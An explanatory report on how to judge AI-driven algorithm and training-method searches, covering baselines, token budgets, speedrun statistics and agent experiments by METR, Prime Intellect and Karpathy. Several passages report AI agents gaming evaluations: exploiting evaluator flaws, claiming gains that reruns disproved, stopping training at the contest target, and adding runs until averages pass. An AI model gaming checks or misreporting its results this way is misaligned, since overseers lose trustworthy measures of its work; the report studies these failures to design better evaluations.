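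For item sizes from 20 to 100, the best thresholds were 5 and 24. With these, the simple rule used 2.7% fewer bins than best fit on lists of 500 items, while FunSearch's rule used 2.0% fewer. On the Weibull lists, another version of the simple rule practically tied with FunSearch's, beating it by 0.12%. Choosing the thresholds took minutes on a laptop. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs. They chose the thresholds separately for each distribution, so their rule would also need retuning for new items, though retuning two numbers is much easier than repeating FunSearch's search.

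Comparison with a tuned baseline can also shrink a SAT solver's lead. Sun and colleagues' AutoSAT system uses language models to improve the rules inside a solver. It beat MiniSat, an older solver, and tuned versions of MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but it beat Kissat and its tuned versions on only 4.

This matters less for Google's scheduler. The white paper doesn't report how much engineers had tuned the old rule, and more tuning might have recovered some of the 0.7% without AlphaEvolve. The search would then deserve less credit, but the new rule would still be better than the one it replaced.

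A search method needs a fair baseline, and the simplest is to ask the model for many separate programs and keep the best. In October 2026, Oved, Pony and colleagues pointed out in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that researchers usually give evolutionary search and this baseline the same number of candidates. An evolutionary search puts earlier programs into each prompt, so each candidate uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), while an independent attempt uses 4,000 to 6,000. With equal numbers of candidates, evolutionary search therefore gets about six times as many tokens.

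A reanalysis compared 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks with 8,000 independently sampled programs per task. With equal token budgets, evolution's lead was at most 5% in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, including one that independent sampling narrowly won. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by 23% to 28%. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

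The change of budget explains less of this than the paper's title suggests. After Oved and colleagues removed programs that exploited the evaluator, evolution's average lead was 9% with equal numbers of candidates and 7% with equal tokens. The largest correction was removing the scheduler that skipped 297 of 300 transactions, which cut a fivefold lead to 2%. They also found a new evaluator flaw in the task about data transfers between cloud regions. The simulator took prices from the submitted plan instead of the real network, so a plan could include false prices that only a comparison with the real network would reveal.

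A lead of 4% or 5% may also be worth having. The comparison stopped when the independent programs ran out, after about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' tokens. Evolution was still improving then, while independent sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, so a longer comparison would probably favour evolution.

Google DeepMind's own tests of AlphaEvolve support the idea that the benefit of evolution depends on the task. Evolution clearly beat repeatedly prompting the model with the same starting program in searches for matrix multiplication formulas and for arrangements of spheres that all touch a central one. Like the Heilbronn problem, both searches benefit from a long series of small improvements. On the other four tasks in Oved and colleagues' study, a developer could have come close to the evolutionary result by sampling programs independently, which is also much easier to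 do in parallel.

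## Changes to how neural networks are trained

A program that trains a neural network produces a slightly different network on each run, because the starting weights depend on a random seed. A modified program can therefore beat the original by luck, and it may take dozens of runs to rule that out. Training runs of a realistic size take too much computation to repeat that often. Small networks need much less, but a change that speeds up their training may do nothing for large ones.

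### A race to a fixed loss

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, as fast as possible on eight H100s. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of about 10.5 million tokens of web text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 4%. The first program took 45 minutes in May 2024, and by March 2026 contributors had cut the time to about 86 seconds.

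Because the target is fixed, entrants can't trade quality for speed. They can make each training step faster, or improve the learning method so that it reaches the target in fewer steps. They may change almost anything except the training and validation text.

One run below 3.28 proves little, so an entrant has to submit enough runs to show that the average loss is at or below 3.28, with p < 0.01. Here p is the chance of seeing results at least this good if the true average were exactly 3.28. The test statistic is:

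t = (3.28 − average loss) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of runs and s is their standard deviation.

An entry from May 2026 shows how the test works. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes how three Yale students added a small correction to the model's attention layers, with a strength that the model learns for each part of a layer. The correction lowered the loss enough for them to remove 30 training steps. They ran each version ten times on the same machine:

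| Version | Scheduled steps | Time (seconds) | Average loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.27941 | 0.00145 |
| Old record, 30 steps fewer | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.28316 | 0.00093 |
| With the correction | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.27865 | 0.00105 |

For the new version, t is 0.00135 / (0.00105 / √10), or about 4.1, which gives p ≈ 0.0014 and passes the rule. This p-value matches only the test against 3.28, though the blog post presents it as a comparison with the old record. The new version's loss is 0.00076 lower than the old record's, with a standard error of 0.00057 on the difference, so p for that comparison is about 0.1.

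The best evidence for the correction comes from the middle row, where the old code runs for the same number of steps. The difference there is 0.0045, about ten times its standard error. The correction almost certainly works, though it saves only 0.7% of the training time.

The contest waives the test for entries that change only how fast the calculations run, since these shouldn't affect learning. In 2025 this exemption let through at least two records, and probably four, with an average loss of about 3.281. The holder of one of the records found the problem by running the test anyway. Jordan let the records stand, and thinks the cause was a change to some constants for 8-bit arithmetic, made while re-timing an earlier record. Even a change meant only to affect speed can alter the rounding, and therefore the loss.

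Times also vary between machines. The old record's official time was about 81.8 seconds, but djdumpling measured it at 85.9 on a rented H100 machine. Entrants therefore run both the current record and their new version on their own hardware and report the difference. In an example from METR (2026), the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the entrant's rerun took 86.74 and the new version took 86.22, a difference of 0.52 seconds. The maintainer checked this difference and subtracted it from the official record to get 85.58.

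### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation σ, and that a change lowers the average loss by d. To detect the change with p < 0.01 in 90% of attempts, a tester needs about this many runs of each version:

n = 2 × (2.33 + 1.28)² × σ² / d² ≈ 26 × (σ / d)²

The number 2.33 comes from the 1% limit on false positives, and 1.28 from the 90% chance of success. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

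The Yale measurements allow this to be converted into training steps. The standard deviation was about 0.0014, and removing 30 steps from the old code raised its loss by 0.00375, or 0.000125 per step. A full run had 1,480 steps, including 40 after the scheduled ones:

| Steps saved by the change | Equivalent difference in loss | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0037 | 4 |
| 1% | 0.0019 | 15 |
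| 0.5% | 0.0009 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 1,500 |

If the tester also has to estimate σ from the same runs, each number rises by one or two. The 30 runs needed to confirm a 1% gain take about 40 minutes on eight GPUs, while the 3,000 for a 0.1% gain take almost three days.

A search that tries each change only once will make many mistakes. A useless change looks better than the original half the time. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.002, so a useless change looks at least 1% better about one time in six, and a change that really saves 1% looks worse than the original equally often.

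Testers can reduce the noise by giving both versions the same seed. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, reports in its August 2026 study *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that many AI agents discovered this method on their own. Running the same program twice with the same seed still gives slightly different losses, because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two versions on a shared seed can reveal smaller gains. But a gain on one seed may not hold on others, so testers need to confirm it on new seeds.

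### How AI-written entries have fared

In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 speedrun records and found four credited jointly to an AI system and a person. One system fused several operations into a single kernel, and another improved a kernel's memory access. A third found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR considered all four real improvements, but none of them deep new ideas. Most recent human records weren't deep either, so four cases aren't enough to show that AI systems' ideas are shallower than people's. The public history also omits failed attempts and doesn't show how much the people guided the systems.

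METR's July experiment gives better evidence because it also covers failures. Six models worked alone from the record of March 2026, each with 32 GPUs and a budget of up to $10,000. METR then did at least 40 reruns of every version that a model had reported as progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had reported progress, but the reruns showed no gain over the starting program. Claude Opus 4.8 made a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1%. METR estimates that human contributors need roughly 16 hours for each 1%, so these gains would take one person two or three days of work.

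The selection effect makes reruns essential in a search this long. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. If all of them had been useless and the agent had averaged eight runs of each, the best would still have appeared, by chance, to save about 0.8% of the steps, nearly as much as the agent's confirmed gain.

A gain can hold up in reruns and still be of little use. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two models' changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, which accounted for 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. These ideas included Opus 4.8's rebalanced training schedule, which removed 60 steps, and GPT-5.5's faster data loading.

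The maintainer rejected two larger changes as brittle. Opus 4.8 had the program continue past its planned end and stop as soon as the loss reached the target of 3.28. GPT-5.5 had it stop updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. Both changes save time in the contest, but they rely on a target that a developer who wants the lowest loss doesn't have. METR regards them as a special case of reward hacking.

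METR had already blocked more direct ways to cheat that agents had tried in earlier versions of the task. These were similar to what o3 did when asked to speed up a training script. A protected program does the timing and checks that the model is untrained at the start. It also calculates the loss from the model's predictions, so an agent can't report a false loss.

Models could also reuse improvements they remembered. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and added a method from a later record. METR discarded those results. None of the models showed any knowledge of records after March 2026, so the gains in the main experiment probably weren't copied.

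Other groups have run longer searches. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that the company Recursive used its automated research system to cut the speedrun record by 2.8%, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs many lines of research at once.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) covers a separate track of the contest, in which entrants can change the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights) and a few related settings. Agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. It built heavily on methods that people had published on the contest's site. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither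 agent improved on the baseline.

The search also kept some harmful changes. After assembling its best program, Claude removed the components one at a time and retuned some settings, which saved about 20 more steps. A harmful component may have helped until Claude made later changes, or it may only have seemed to help.

In August, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reduced this to 2,726, while the human record had reached 2,600. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs, and the best programs combined ideas similar to published ones. This track measures steps, not time, so Fable 5's 17% reduction may not be a 17% speedup, because a more complicated optimizer can make every step slower.

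For each claimed record, the evaluator trained the program on eight seeds that the agent couldn't change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859. Prime Intellect put the chance of passing by luck at about one in a thousand, but if the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0014 across seeds, the chance is about one in 450. Using a fixed set of seeds prevents an agent from adding runs until the average happens to pass, which agents had tried in earlier experiments. But an agent that makes many claims gets many chances to pass by luck, and because the eight seeds never change, its program may become tuned to them. A final test on new seeds would resolve both problems.

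### Karpathy's 700 experiments

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published an experiment called autoresearch. A coding agent edited the program that trains a small language model, trained the model for about five minutes, and kept the edit if the loss on the validation text fell. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

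gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) emphasizes that the gains added up and carried over to a larger model. The search used a model with 12 layers, and Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to one with 24. Its training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or by about 11%. The larger model had played no part in the search, so this was a held-out test, and 11% is a large gain for a program that Karpathy had already tuned by hand.

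The test shows that the 20 changes help as a group, but not that each one helps. If only 1% of useless edits had passed by luck, about 7 of the 20 would be useless. Removing one change at a time from the larger model, as Prime Intellect did with its small model, would show which ones matter. This check is optional for someone who only wants faster training, but it is important for anyone who wants to use one of the changes elsewhere.

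Automated searches like this one use the same validation text to judge hundreds of edits, so some may help mainly on that text. Jordan and colleagues answer a similar objection to the speedrun, that it is "just overfitting to val loss", with a test on a larger model. They scaled up the October 2024 speedrun program to train a model with 1.5 billion weights, which matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The computing cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline. This is good evidence for the early changes, but it doesn't cover the dozens of records since then.

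A rough calculation suggests that in the speedrun, lucky seeds are a bigger danger than overfitting to the text. Suppose the difference between two versions' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 10.5 million tokens, the average difference would vary with the choice of text by 0.5 / √10,500,000, or about 0.00015. That is a ninth of the variation between seeds, though the true figure is probably higher because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Measuring the winner's loss on fresh text would check for overfitting without further training.

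### Claims that shrank when researchers tuned the baseline

Long before agents began looking for better optimizers, researchers had proposed many that they claimed could train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them and found that none was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

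Much of the claimed advantage came from poor settings for AdamW. Many earlier papers had used a published recipe for a model with about 100 million weights. Changing only the recipe's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer with carefully chosen settings could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW without being any better.

Comparing two optimizers at the same settings is also unfair, because they may need different ones. For example, the best value for weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change did.

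To calculate a speedup, they fitted a curve showing how AdamW's loss falls as it trains on more text. If a new optimizer reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and the curve shows that AdamW needs 13 billion to match it, the speedup is 1.3. This measure leaves out the extra time that some optimizers need for each step, which earlier work had put at under 10% with a good implementation.

Comparing optimizers before the end of training can also mislead. The learning rate usually falls towards the end, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross during this phase, sometimes more than once. A search that stops runs early to save money may therefore keep the wrong candidate. Prime Intellect saw GPT-5.5 do this in its May experiment. Prime Intellect also found that agents didn't always retune basic settings such as the learning rate before rejecting a new optimizer,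 so they may have discarded some good ideas.

The choice of baseline matters just as much when a language model proposes the change. *EvoPINN* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search for better ways to train neural networks that solve physics equations. Its final test was well designed. The researchers fixed the winning method, retrained it from scratch on five seeds, and measured its error on data that the search had not used. They also compared the method with the best of 16 expert designs.

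On one equation, the new method had an error of 0.0041, about 170 times smaller than the starting method's 0.70 but only 0.0006 below the best expert design's 0.0047. Results for the new method and the expert design varied between seeds by 0.0008 to 0.0010. If these figures are standard deviations, a difference of at least 0.0006 would arise by chance about one time in five. By the formula above, confirming a true gain of this size would take nearly 70 runs of each method.

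### Whether the gains survive in larger models

Wen and colleagues also tested the optimizer Muon, the speedrun's best-known invention. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while Muon updates a whole matrix of weights at once and makes the update nearly orthogonal, so that a few directions don't dominate it. Muon was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, it no longer improved the average score on other language tests. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

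However, METR notes that developers have used Muon in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Kimi K2 uses a modified version, and its developers' choice doesn't show how much time Muon saved. But they are unlikely to have risked an expensive training run on an optimizer they expected to be worse. The prediction for 7 billion weights extrapolates well beyond the sizes that Wen and colleagues measured, so it is weak evidence against Muon in large models.

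Even careful comparisons can disagree. Another group found that two other optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this result mainly to that group's smaller batches, meaning less text per update. They also found that Muon did best with less training text, but an optimizer called Soap overtook it with more. A result from one model size, batch size and amount of text may therefore not apply to another.

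Testing every combination takes a lot of computation. The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. By late 2025, a speedrun entry trained 124 million weights on 0.73 billion tokens. The longest runs by Wen and colleagues trained 1.2 billion weights on 193 billion tokens, which takes about 2,600 times as much computation. Thirty runs at that size, enough to confirm a 1% gain if the noise were the same, would take as much computation as about 77,000 speedrun runs. Commercial models are far larger.

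Another approach, which takes less compute, is to train both versions at several small sizes, tune each one, and see whether the gain grows or shrinks as the models get larger. Karpathy's test was a simple form of this, with two sizes. It is the most direct evidence that training changes found by an AI agent can carry over to a larger model, but both models were small, and the 11% gain at 24 layers could disappear in a model a hundred times larger.

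There is less evidence that the agents' speedrun gains would carry over to other models. The maintainer described the changes in METR's experiment as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Settings tuned for one model often need retuning for another. A faster way of loading data, like GPT-5.5's, is more likely to help elsewhere because it doesn't depend on how the model learns. Prime Intellect is also unsure whether the methods from its experiments would work at scale.
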